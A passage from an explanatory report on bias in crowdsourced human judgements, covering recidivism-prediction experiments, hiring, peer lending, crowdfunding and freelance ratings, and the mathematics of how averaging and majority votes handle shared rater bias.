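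Bansak also found higher false positive rates for Black defendants in the statistical models, which had no information about race. Prejudice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the crowd's errors, though it may explain some of it. Bansak left open whether such gaps count as bias.

### Feedback and base rates

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, the risk-assessment specialists Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that Dressel and Farid had made the task too easy. They pointed out that raters saw only facts known to predict crime and that the feedback after each answer trained them. A judge must pick out the relevant facts from a large file and rarely learns what happened later. Holsinger and colleagues also suspected that the task's title, "Predicting Crime", attracted people interested in the subject, and that the bonus encouraged some to look up the best predictors,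 but they offered no evidence that anyone did. Several of them had built careers on developing and studying risk tools, so they were hardly neutral, although they said they had no ties to COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the objections about feedback and selected facts. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged people from four sets of records. About half of the raters in each set, chosen at random, received feedback. Raters gave the probability of a new arrest, not a new crime, on a 30-point scale. The researchers paid them a bonus based on the Brier score, which gives raters a reason to report the probability they believe.

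Feedback made little difference on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. Raters were 64 percent accurate with it and 62 percent without, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Feedback helped much more when raters judged the same people but predicted arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11 percent. Raters were 60 percent accurate without feedback, but those who received it reached 83 percent by their last ten cases. COMPAS and the researchers' own model were both 89 percent accurate.

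The 89 percent accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody will be arrested. The raters' 60 percent means 400 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and no more than about 110 of those can be missed arrests. So raters wrongly predicted a violent crime for at least 290 of the roughly 890 people who had no such arrest, or about one in three, even though they were repeatedly told how rare the outcome was. Feedback helped mainly by making them predict a violent crime less often.

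When an outcome is rare, such as violence, fraud or child abuse, a crowd that has only read the base rate may still predict it for far too many people. A model trained on those labels will learn to overpredict too. The experiment on Dressel and Farid's question would not have revealed this problem, because the base rate there was close to one half, so a rater who guessed yes about half the time would not overpredict by much.

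Farid replied in Scientific American that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback "a little too literally", because judges and probation officers learn a lot about people over years of work. That is a fair defence of the comparison with professionals, though Lin and colleagues note that judges may never find out what happened to the people they released. The defence does not help someone collecting crowd labels, because online raters lack that experience.

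Developers usually can't give feedback on the cases they want labelled, because they don't know the outcomes yet, but they can first give raters practice cases with known outcomes. The practice cases need to have about the same base rate as the real ones, since raters who practise on a set in which half the people reoffend will learn to expect half. Feedback also teaches raters any bias in the records, as does a bonus for matching them. In Dressel and Farid's sample, the records listed 57 percent of Black defendants and 37 percent of white defendants as reoffenders, and a rater who sees race could start applying that difference to individuals.

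### More facts about each defendant

Lin and colleagues also varied how much information raters saw. Two of their sets of records came from a different risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers areas such as work, education, friends and drug use. Some raters saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age, sex and ten sentences, one for each area the tool covers, describing details such as whether a drinking problem interfered with the person's job.

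The extra facts barely changed the raters' accuracy or their ranking of defendants by risk, but they improved the ranking by the researchers' statistical model. In a group of people on probation in a southwestern state, 9 percent returned to prison or jail. Raters with the longer descriptions put only 58 percent of those who returned in the riskier half of their list, compared with the 50 percent expected from drawing names at random. The LSI-R put 74 percent in the riskier half, and the researchers' model put 80 percent there.

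All ten sentences described known risk factors, so the task was still simpler than reading a court file. Lin and colleagues suggest also testing irrelevant and distracting information. This experiment's result is a reason to keep descriptions on a rating page short, because longer ones take more time to read and the crowd did not use the added information well. Longer descriptions also include more details that could prompt a stereotype, such as those about friends or neighbourhood, although the experiment did not measure that.

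### Photographs and race labels

In Dressel and Farid's second version, race was a single word in a block of text, so raters may have skipped over it. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, asked whether raters would react to race if it were harder to miss.

The researchers first repeated the original experiment with race hidden, and reported how often individual raters were wrong instead of taking a majority vote. They then ran four new versions with 400 raters each, showing no race, a race label, a photograph, or both. They had no photographs of the real defendants, so they used pictures of other people of the same race, sex and approximate age from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. Raters learned this only afterwards. In the new versions, the researchers no longer gave feedback and paid raters $1.50 instead of $1. They expected the 50 profiles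 to take about ten minutes, or around 12 seconds each.

The false positive rates of individual raters were:

| Version | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid, race hidden, feedback | 46.7% | 31.1% | 15.6 |
| Repeat with new raters, race hidden, feedback | 45.3% | 36.1% | 9.2 |
| Race hidden, no feedback | 48.6% | 37.8% | 10.8 |
| Race label, no feedback | 47.7% | 38.7% | 9.0 |
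| Photograph, no feedback | 47.3% | 40.0% | 7.3 |
| Label and photograph, no feedback | 44.7% | 38.2% | 6.5 |

The gap appears in every row, but its size is uncertain. It fell from 15.6 to 9.2 points when the researchers repeated the same task with new raters, although they found no significant difference in overall error rates between the two crowds. A developer who measures the gap on one crowd should therefore expect a noticeably different figure from another.

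Neither the label nor the photograph had a significant effect alone. Together they reduced the share of defendants whom raters expected to reoffend from 54.7 to 53.1 percent. Nearly all of the change came from female raters, whose share of yes answers fell from 56.6 to 54.0 percent, while men's fell from 52.4 to 52.2 percent. Among women, the significant change was for Black defendants, from 63.3 to 59.2 percent, and the figure for white defendants barely changed.

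This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, and it did not make the labels more accurate. Raters wrongly predicted reoffending for fewer Black defendants, but they also missed more of those who did reoffend, and the false negative rate rose from 28.3 to 30.0 percent. They had become less willing to predict that Black defendants would reoffend without getting better at telling which ones would.

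With race hidden, the women predicted reoffending for 63.3 percent of Black defendants and 49.3 percent of white defendants, a demographic parity gap of 14 points. They overpredicted reoffending in both groups, but the gap in the arrest records was larger, at 20 points. Those records may exaggerate the difference between the groups, in which case the women's smaller gap could still be too large.

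### The same profile shown as Black and as white

Mallari and colleagues also ran a paired-profile test to isolate the effect of race. They recruited 800 women and 800 men. Each rater saw 20 profiles three times in mixed order, once with a Black person's photograph and label, once with a white person's, and once with neither. Half the profiles were male and half female, because the original sample contained few women.

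| Raters who expected the person to reoffend | No race | Shown as white | Shown as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 53.4% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Women | 54.8% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Men | 52.2% | 52.9% | 52.4% |

Changing the race shown in a profile from white to Black reduced predictions of reoffending by one percentage point. This small difference was statistically significant because there were 32,000 answers for each version. Raters' answers varied far more for other reasons. Across the three showings of a profile, their average agreement was 75 percent.

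Mallari and colleagues conclude that race affected women's answers but not men's. Their evidence for a difference between the sexes is weaker than this suggests, because they tested each sex separately instead of testing the difference between the two effects directly. Men's answers moved in the same direction as women's, by half a point compared with 1.3 points. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men is not in itself evidence that the two groups differ.

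Among women raters, the effect came mostly from profiles of female defendants. These raters expected 51.0 percent of the female defendants shown as white to reoffend and 49.0 percent of those shown as Black. For male defendants, the figures were 63.1 and 62.4 percent, and the difference was not significant.

The version without race is harder to interpret. Hiding race produced more predictions of reoffending than showing a label and photograph in the earlier experiment, but fewer in the paired test. The earlier version without race had only text, while the paired test showed an icon reading "Image Unavailable" and mixed these profiles with others that had faces. Either change could have caused the reversal, and the researchers could not tell which. The version without race is therefore a poor baseline for deciding whether raters were harsh to one group or lenient to the other, and a developer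 running a similar test should compare the two races directly.

### Balanced cases and a mixed panel

Biswas and colleagues (2020) changed both the cases and the raters, giving a balanced set of Broward County defendants to a panel that was half Black and half white. Error rates for Black and white defendants were closer together than in the earlier crowd experiments. Black and white raters each slightly favoured defendants of their own race.

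Balancing the outcomes could not have produced the smaller gap by arithmetic alone, because false positive rates count only non-reoffenders. In the invented example, 24 of the 52 non-reoffenders in group C have long records. If the developer draws 50 reoffenders and 50 non-reoffenders at random from a larger group like C, about 46 percent of the non-reoffenders will still have long records, and raters using the same rule will still wrongly label them. When base rates are equal, Chouldechova's formula no longer requires the error rates to differ, but equal base rates don't make the error rates equal. So unless the chosen cases happened to be easier in one group, the raters must have answered differently. The more even mix of outcomes may have changed their expectations, or the different panel may have mattered. The experiment changed both, so it can't separate their effects.

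The own-group preference is also hard to reconcile with the paired-profile test. About 72 percent of the raters in that test were white. If they had favoured their own race, profiles shown as white should have received fewer predictions of reoffending, but they received more. Both effects were small and may depend on details of the page or on who signed up.

### Showing raters an algorithm's score

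Some developers may want to help raters by showing an algorithm's estimate beside the profile. Green and Chen (2019) tested this on Mechanical Turk, and Mallari and colleagues cite the result as a contrast to their own. Raters who saw the estimate shifted towards higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. They were still less accurate than the algorithm, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's.

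If raters see an algorithm's predictions before they answer, their labels will partly copy those predictions, and a model trained on the labels will reproduce the algorithm's errors as well as the crowd's. The labels will also agree with the algorithm more than independent judgements would, which will look like confirmation if the developer later compares the two. It is safer to collect the ratings without showing the predictions and make the comparison afterwards.

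### Why raters were more lenient when race was conspicuous

These experiments repeatedly found large gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants, whether or not raters knew the defendants' race. Individual raters wrongly predicted reoffending 6.5 to 15.6 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Where researchers isolated the direct effect of race, it was much smaller, at about one percentage point, and its direction varied. Adding a race label made no significant difference, a label with a photograph made women more lenient towards Black defendants, and displaying an algorithm's score raised predictions of reoffending for Black defendants.

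The leniency is surprising because other research that Mallari and colleagues review found that people judged Black defendants more harshly. They suggest that raters noticed race was involved and overcorrected to avoid appearing biased, even to themselves. This would explain why stating the defendant's race had an effect only when raters also saw a photograph, and why only ratings of Black defendants changed. It does not explain why a photograph alone had no effect, since a photograph usually makes race obvious. The researchers say that race can be difficult to infer from a picture, but they did not ask raters what race they had seen.

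They also propose that photographs humanise defendants, so that raters hesitate to call them future criminals. The evidence for this is poor. If it were true, a photograph without a label should have had the same effect, and white defendants should have benefited too. In the paired test, raters predicted reoffending more often for profiles with faces than for profiles without them. The researchers suggest that the humanising effect may have carried over to ratings of the profiles without faces. That could explain a smaller difference, but it does not easily explain a reversed one.

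Raters may instead have been reasoning about the police. Someone who believes that officers stop and charge Black people more readily could treat three convictions as weaker evidence of criminal behaviour when the defendant is Black. That rater would be deliberately using race to interpret the record, rather than correcting a prejudice. This reasoning would be coherent because raters were asked about committing a crime, but scoring their answers against arrests could penalise it. None of these experiments collected raters' reasons, so this explanation is untested.

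The two explanations have different implications for ordinary labelling work. If raters were correcting themselves because the page drew attention to race, the leniency could disappear on a page that does not, or when raters are tired after many cases. If they were discounting police records, the leniency should persist wherever they know the person's race, but disappear for facts that do not depend on the police. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by showing each rater only one version of a profile, varying how conspicuous race is, and asking afterwards what the rater thought the study was about.

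A developer can proceed without that experiment but has to run a paired-profile test on the actual page, with the wording, layout, pay and kind of rater planned for the real job. In Mallari and colleagues' work, replacing a blank space with an icon may have shifted the answers more than the defendant's race did. Even if the test finds no direct effect, the developer has to compare error rates between groups, because Dressel and Farid's raters produced a ten-point gap without seeing anyone's race.

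## Rating applicants, borrowers and workers: where stereotypes show

Raters who judged defendants could use the defendants' criminal records. People who judge job applicants, borrowers or freelancers may have only a name, a photograph and a few lines of self-description, which leaves more room for their beliefs about women, Black people or foreigners to influence them. In experiments on these judgements, researchers decide whose name or face goes on each profile, as in the paired-profile test, but the applicants are usually invented and nobody gets the job. Observational studies look at real loans, pledges and reviews, where people had their own money at stake, but the researchers can't be sure that the people they compare were equally good.

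### Choosing from a list of candidates

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, recruited more than 4,900 Mechanical Turk workers to choose candidates for 14 jobs. Each rater read eight biographies with similar qualifications and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male and female names at random, so the same biography had a man's name for some raters and a woman's for others. When a list had four men and four women, women would make up half the choices on average if raters had no gender preference.

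| Job | Women in the real workforce | Women among the four chosen | Significant bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | No |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | No |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | Yes |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | No |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | Yes |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | Yes |
| Administrative assistant | 71.7% | 54% | No |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | Yes |

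The researchers found no significant bias in ten of the 14 jobs. Raters recommended female plumbers as often as male ones, although hardly any plumbers are women. This null result is substantial, but only 100 raters saw a balanced list for each job, and chance alone could put the share of women recommended anywhere from about 46 to 54 percent. The study could therefore have missed a preference of two or three points.

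The bias against female urologists is doubtful for the same reason. Women made up the same share of the urologists chosen as of the orthopaedic surgeons, and the result was significant almost entirely because six raters chose no women, when only one or two such raters would be expected by chance. The evidence of a preference for female obstetrician-gynaecologists is much stronger, because sixteen raters chose four women, when one or two would be expected to do so by chance.

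Raters of both sexes explained that a friend would probably prefer a woman for this kind of care. They were predicting what a patient would want rather than judging who is the better doctor, but a model trained on their choices would not separate the two. Women raters accounted for most of the preference for female obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies. For some other jobs, men and women had opposite preferences that cancelled out, so the overall result depended on who had signed up.

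The preferences were not significant among raters' first choices alone. The researchers suggest that raters concentrate on qualifications when picking the best candidate and rely on stereotypes for their lower choices. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, the likely explanation is simply the smaller sample. Women received 59 percent of first choices, almost the same as their 60 percent of all choices, but there were only a quarter as many first choices to analyse.

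A newer experiment also found no preference between men and women, but a clear preference for American freelancers over Indian ones. In *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, Zheng and Shan (2025) used a language model to write pairs of closely matched freelancer profiles and asked Mechanical Turk workers whom they would hire. Names signalled each freelancer's sex and country. Women won 52 percent of 993 contests against men from the same country, which is within the range of chance. American men won 61 percent of contests against Indian men, and American women won 55 percent against Indian women. The choices alone don't show whether raters thought less of Indian freelancers' skills, expected trouble with language and time zones, or preferred people from their own country.

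Wilson and colleagues tested 528 people in a recent résumé-screening experiment, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, people followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Raters who are even-handed on their own can therefore produce heavily biased labels if they consult a biased tool.

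### When a group average replaces missing facts

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating equally qualified people differently. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker dislikes a group and will give something up to avoid its members. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker lacks facts about the individual and so relies on beliefs about the group.

Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures ability imperfectly. The best estimate of someone's ability lies between their own score and their group's average:

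estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and one from a group that averages 50. If r is 0.5, the employer estimates their abilities at 65 and 60. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. The gap is (1 − r) × 10, so it shrinks as the test improves. An employer who dislikes the second group might instead take five points off each of its members' estimates, however good the test was. Researchers can therefore learn something about the cause of a gap by giving raters more information about each person and checking whether the gap shrinks. But a shrinking gap does not show whether the raters' beliefs about the groups are true, because a gap caused by a false belief shrinks too.

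Even if the averages are correct, the applicant from the lower-scoring group loses five points because of other people's results. Real raters also often get the averages wrong or exaggerate them, as Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) found in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*. They gave people recruited on Prolific a maths and science test and set a pass mark. Other Prolific users then guessed who had passed and earned a bonus for a correct answer. The evaluators knew each candidate's sex and the pass rates for men and women in that candidate's pool. They could also buy up to five clues about the candidate's performance, at five cents each.

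In two of the four pools, men and women had the same pass rate, either 60 or 40 percent. In the other two, 60 percent of one sex had passed and 40 percent of the other. Averaged over all four, evaluators treated men and women alike. But a man from a group with a 60 percent pass rate was six percentage points more likely to get a "pass" if the women in his pool had done worse than if they had done equally well. Women gained in the same way when the men had done worse. The comparison made each group look more typical of its stereotype. Accurate statistical discrimination can't explain this effect, because the other group's results are irrelevant to whether a candidate passed. Dislike of one sex can't explain it either, because both sexes gained.

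Evaluators made fewer mistakes when they had more facts, but many didn't ask for them. In nearly a quarter of cases they bought no clues, and those who bought none had started with more biased guesses. Evaluators were wrong 25 percent of the time when they chose how many clues to see, compared with 16 percent when they had to see all five. Lin and colleagues' raters had gained little from longer descriptions of defendants, perhaps because ten sentences about someone's life are harder to use than five clues of the same kind. A developer who has a few informative facts should show them for every case rather than make raters request them. Telling raters how groups compare is also risky, even if the figures are accurate.

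### Lenders on Prosper

On the website Prosper, ordinary people lent money directly to strangers. A borrower posted a request, and lenders bid to supply at least $50 each. The loan went ahead if the bids covered the full amount, and further bids could lower the interest rate. Lenders saw the borrower's credit grade, debts and income, and any photograph or description they had added.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *What's in a Picture?*, compared loan requests with similar financial details but different people in the photographs. Their data covered 110,333 requests from June 2006 to May 2007, of which 9.3 percent were funded. Research assistants recorded the apparent race, sex and age of the people pictured. Requests that showed a Black person were 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less likely to be funded than comparable requests that showed a white person, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. Black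 borrowers who did get a loan paid interest rates 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher. Women were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to be funded than comparable men in one of the two main analyses, and they paid slightly lower interest rates.

Without adjustment for finances, the racial gap was five points, so differences in credit and loan terms explained about half of it. Factors the researchers did not measure, such as details in the photographs or longer descriptions, could explain part of the rest. McAlvanah, in *Discussion of What's in a Picture?*, also pointed out that borrowers chose whether to post a photograph, and those who did might differ from those who did not. The gap remained when Pope and Sydnor looked only at requests with photographs, which partly addresses this concern, but Black and white borrowers might still have had different reasons for posting one.

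Ravina (2008) studied a smaller sample from the same website, one month of requests, and found no racial difference in the chance of funding, although Black borrowers again paid more. Pope and Sydnor reply that her estimates were too imprecise to rule out theirs.

Prosper also recorded who repaid, so its data could be used to test why lenders discriminated. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.3 to 8.6 percentage points less over three years than loans to white borrowers, because Black borrowers were about 36 percent more likely to default than white borrowers with similar profiles. These returns are partly projections, since the loans were only seven to 19 months old. If lenders had judged the risks correctly and cared only about money, the two groups' loans would have earned the same after defaults. If lenders had disliked Black borrowers, they would have demanded extra interest, and those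 loans would have earned more.

Pope and Sydnor think the most likely explanation is that lenders knew race was related to things they couldn't see, such as education and family support, but underestimated how much these mattered. The result counts against simple dislike as the main cause. It does not make the treatment fair to a Black borrower who would have repaid but was less likely to get a loan because of how other people behaved.

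### Crowdfunding

Kickstarter backers pledge money to creative projects, usually in return for a product, and a project receives nothing unless it reaches its target. *The Colorblind Crowd?* (Younkin and Kuppuswamy, 2018) combined records of 7,617 projects with experiments. In the records, Black men were significantly less likely to get funding than similar white men. Weaker projects or smaller networks of friends could explain that gap, but in the experiments people rated an identical project as lower in quality when they believed its founder was a Black man.

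The Lazaridis Institute's *Do Consumers’ Racial Biases Affect the Bottom Line of Founders* describes a later study in which the same researchers asked more than 2,400 people to evaluate crowdfunding projects, with the founder's race chosen at random. Most participants recommended a price, and they tended to suggest lower prices for Black founders' products when the product was novel or its category was diverse.

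The gap also changes with the political climate. In *Everyone Steps Back?*, Bai, Kerr and colleagues (2024) analysed 150,282 American Kickstarter projects from 2009 to 2021, inferring creators' ethnicity from their names. They compared success rates with an index of how often newspapers linked migration with fear. The gap between white and minority creators was 4.4 percent when the index was in its lower half and 9.2 percent when it was in its top quarter. Scores for project quality did not explain the change, and support fell as much in liberal cities as in conservative ones. Asian creators were an exception in calm periods, when their success rates were slightly higher than those of white creators.

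A crowd's bias may therefore change over time. Labels a developer collects during a heated election might differ from labels for the same cases six months later, and the results of a paired-profile test run in one period may not hold for the other.

These figures probably exaggerate how much each backer's opinion changed. Only 5 percent of projects with ten or fewer backers succeeded, compared with 58 percent of those with 11 to 20 and 86 percent of those with more. If a few people hesitate, a project can go from likely success to likely failure. Similarly, a few raters can change a crowd label when the raters are closely divided.

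Women do better than men on Kickstarter, contrary to the usual expectation about business funding. In *Crowdfunding helps women succeed in tech because venture capital won't*, the researcher Ethan Mollick told Popular Science that a woman was 13 percent more likely to succeed than a man seeking the same amount for the same kind of project. In technology, 65 percent of women's campaigns reached their target, compared with 30 percent of men's, although women ran a tenth of the campaigns. The technology figures do not adjust for preparation, and women who enter a field dominated by men may be unusually well prepared.

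A stereotype may also have helped women. ScienceBlog describes a study of 416 Kickstarter projects in which women were again more successful, followed by an experiment with 73 amateur investors. The experiment suggested that investors were more willing to fund women because they saw them as more trustworthy. A developer who checks only for bias against women would miss this.

### Ratings of people who have done the work

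Customers who rate a cleaner or a web designer have seen the work, so they should need stereotypes less. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, collected the profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, which offers household help, and 9,788 on Fiverr, which offers online services. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the race and sex of the people in the profile photographs.

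On TaskRabbit, Black workers received lower ratings than white workers with similar experience. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with averages of 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Race had no significant overall relationship with the number of reviews. White women received 10 percent fewer reviews than white men who had completed as many tasks.

The gaps on Fiverr were larger. Black workers received 38 percent fewer reviews than white workers, and their average rating was 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3. But the researchers did not adjust for how many jobs Fiverr workers had completed, so the gap in reviews could mean that customers hired Black workers less often or that they reviewed them less often afterwards. The average ratings are also hard to interpret because they apparently count unrated workers as zeros. Fiverr customers give between one and five stars,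 yet the median for workers without a photograph was zero. The median was 4.8 for white workers and 4.6 for Black workers.

Women on Fiverr had slightly higher ratings than men, and in database work women averaged 3.5 and men 2.8. Zheng and Shan found the opposite on Freelancer.com, where women were more likely than men to receive less than five stars. Neither study measured the quality of the work, so the differences in ratings could reflect bias, performance or which customers hired whom. Raters in Zheng and Shan's hiring experiment had shown no preference between men and women, yet the Freelancer.com ratings differed by gender, so a developer can't use a hiring experiment to show that customer ratings are unbiased.

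### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several findings suggest that people use race as a substitute for missing facts. Younkin and Kuppuswamy reduced the gap in their experiments by showing awards or earlier support for the project, by showing that Black founders had succeeded before, or by hiding race. They think the assumption that Black founders produce lower quality is mostly unconscious. On Airbnb, a review on a guest's page can reduce discrimination against Black guests, according to a summary of earlier research in *No matter what the name, we’re all the same?*

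The Prosper data are less clear on whether the gap shrinks when there is good evidence about the individual, because the answer depends on the measure. Among borrowers with the worst credit, Black borrowers were 37 percent less likely to get a loan than white ones, and among those with the best credit they were 12 percent less likely, so the relative gap shrank as credit improved. The gap in percentage points was larger among borrowers with good credit, at four to six points, than among those with the worst credit, at 1.3 points, because few people with bad credit got loans at all.

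The idea that people favour the sex they associate with a job explains the preference for female nannies, but not why raters chose women as plumbers half the time or why women did so well with technology projects. Professional recruiters may behave differently, since *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which women were at a disadvantage in male-dominated fields, especially with older recruiters.

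The evidence that impressions from faces affect lending is weaker. Prosper borrowers who looked unhappy were 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points less likely to get a loan, but they appeared in only 1 percent of the photographs. Pope and Sydnor found no significant effect of attractiveness, but Ravina, who measured it more carefully, found a strong one.

Own-group preference is hard to separate from prejudice against other groups. *Gender dynamics in crowdfunding (Kickstarter)* reports that men and women both tended to back creators of their own sex, and Biswas and colleagues' raters slightly favoured defendants of their own race. On Kickstarter, minorities made up an average of 11 percent of a minority creator's backers and 4 percent of a white creator's. Some of those backers were probably friends and relatives. And because most backers are white, either own-group preference or prejudice against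 minorities would leave minority creators with less money. An experiment can separate the two by having raters from each group judge the same profiles. If every group marks down the same people, own-group preference is not the cause.

### Paid raters and people with something to lose

Peng and colleagues paid their raters about $15 an hour regardless of their answers, and the friend who needed a plumber was fictional. Prosper lenders showed a large racial gap even though they lost real money when they misjudged a borrower, while several groups of paid raters showed no gap. In a test of real employers by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

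These results do not show that paid raters are free of prejudice. Raters know that someone is studying their answers, and they may guess why two similar profiles have different names. They also have to judge every case, whereas a lender can skip a listing after a glance. The studies also covered different decisions in different decades. No experiment described here gave the same cases to paid raters and to people with a real stake, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to the stake.

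Instead of paying raters, developers sometimes train models on decisions that people made for their own reasons, such as which loans to fund. A model trained on Prosper's funding decisions would learn the racial gap along with the lenders' mistakes about risk. Training on repayment would be better, but only 10,207 of the 110,333 requests became loans, and nobody knows whether the unfunded loans would have been repaid.

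## Choosing how many raters and whom: why numbers do not cancel a shared bias

After settling what raters see, the developer chooses how many people will rate each case and where to find them. Each extra rating costs about as much as the last but usually adds less, and after some point it adds almost nothing. More raters do not remove an error that most of them share, and they can make it worse if the label is a majority vote.

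### The error of an average

Suppose raters score each defendant's risk from 0 to 100, and we know the correct score. Each rating equals the correct score, plus a shared bias b, plus a personal error that varies around zero with a standard deviation of s. The correlation r between two raters' personal errors on the same case is 0 if one person's error is no guide to the other's and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

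Averaging n ratings leaves b unchanged. To find the variance of the average personal error, add n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) cross terms of rs², then divide by n². Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

mean squared error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The square root of this is the typical error. If b is 5, s is 20 and r is 0, the typical error falls from 20.6 points with one rater to 6.7 with 20. Adding more raters can never bring it below 5, and even a small correlation raises that limit.

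| Raters | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.1 | Effective raters, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

The last column shows how many independent raters would reduce personal error by the same amount:

effective number of raters = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r between raters is 0.1, averaging a thousand raters is about as precise as averaging ten independent ones. The effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/r, so the developer gains little by going from 20 ratings per case to 100. With the same total budget, collecting five ratings per case instead of 20 would cover four times as many cases but raise the typical error from 9.1 points to 11.7.

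The bias b and the correlation r are different problems. Raters who score everyone in a group five points too high have a shared bias. Their errors are correlated when the same case misleads most of them. For example, if a description makes a minor scuffle sound like a serious assault, most raters will score that person too high, but another description may make them score someone too low. Those errors can cancel over the whole data set and still leave the crowd wrong about each person.

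Now suppose raters score members of group A five points too high and members of group B correctly. Their scores will favour group B by five points on average, whether there is one rater or a thousand. Adding raters only makes this gap look more trustworthy. If r is 0, the average scores from two separate crowds of 100 will typically differ by about three points for the same person in group A, but each will be about five points too high. A developer who repeats the rating and gets nearly the same answer could mistake consistency for accuracy.

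Taking the median doesn't remove a shared bias. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that a few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median guess for the weight of Galton's ox. The median protects labels from a few careless raters in the same way. But if most raters overestimate the risk from a group, the median will be an overestimate too.

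### Majority votes can widen the gap

Yes-or-no votes behave differently from averages. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

To see why, suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. If each voter has probability p of being right, then in such a close vote the chance that the majority was wrong and both newcomers correct it is (1 − p)p², and the chance that it was right and both newcomers overturn it is p(1 − p)². The first is larger whenever p is more than one half.

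The theorem has an awkward consequence when raters judge one group better than another. In this invented example, a single rater wrongly flags 45 percent of the harmless people in group A and 35 percent of those in group B. Everyone within a group is equally likely to be flagged, and raters err independently. The last column shows the results if the rate in group A were 55 percent.

| Raters | Wrongly flagged, group A | Wrongly flagged, group B | Gap in points | Group A if one rater errs 55% of the time |
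|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 40.7% | 23.5% | 17.2 | 59.3% |
| 11 | 36.7% | 14.9% | 21.8 | 63.3% |
| 21 | 32.1% | 7.7% | 24.4 | 67.9% |
| 51 | 23.6% | 1.4% | 22.2 | 76.4% |
| 101 | 15.6% | 0.1% | 15.5 | 84.4% |

Larger crowds make fewer mistakes about both groups, but at first they improve much faster for group B. The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to a peak of 24.6 with 25 to 27 raters, and it takes about 160 raters to bring it back down to 10. Dressel and Farid used 20 raters per defendant, which would more than double the original gap in this example.

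A bound in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) helps explain the difference in speed. The chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so the number of raters needed for a given guarantee depends on how far p is above one half. Raters are right about harmless people 55 percent of the time in group A and 65 percent in group B. Their advantage over chance is a third as large in group A, so under this bound group A needs nine times as many raters for the same guarantee.

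If each rater wrongly flags 55 percent of the harmless people in group A, adding raters makes the labels worse. Under a majority vote, going from one rater to 101 raises the share wrongly flagged from 55 to 84 percent. A single rater still labels some of these people correctly, but the majority vote overrules most of those labels.

Pooling also increased one kind of error among novices in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*. Combining professional analysts' decisions by majority vote eliminated nearly all their mistakes. Combining novices' decisions identified more true matches but also produced many more false ones. A shared tendency to say "match" could produce this result if most novices were fooled by the same similar-looking prints.

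### When the gap converges, and how large it can get

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, proved more general results about majority votes. They showed that, under a certain condition, the demographic parity gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows.

The condition requires enough good raters to outweigh the bad ones. Suppose good raters are right at least 60 percent of the time about both groups and every kind of case. In the worst case, where all the other raters are always wrong, good raters must make up more than 83 percent of the crowd for most votes to be right on average. If good raters are right at least 75 percent of the time, they must make up more than two thirds. In general, their share must exceed 1/(1 + 2ε), where ε is their minimum accuracy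 minus one half.

The 45 percent example meets the condition, but the 55 percent version does not. The gap in the 45 percent example eventually disappears because none of the people in it should be flagged. Convergence on the true labels does not guarantee equal labels across groups, since even perfect labels have a gap when the base rates differ. A question about fairness may have no true labels to converge on.

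For small crowds, Singer and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap:

gap in the majority vote ≤ 0.469 × (sum of the raters' own gaps)/√V

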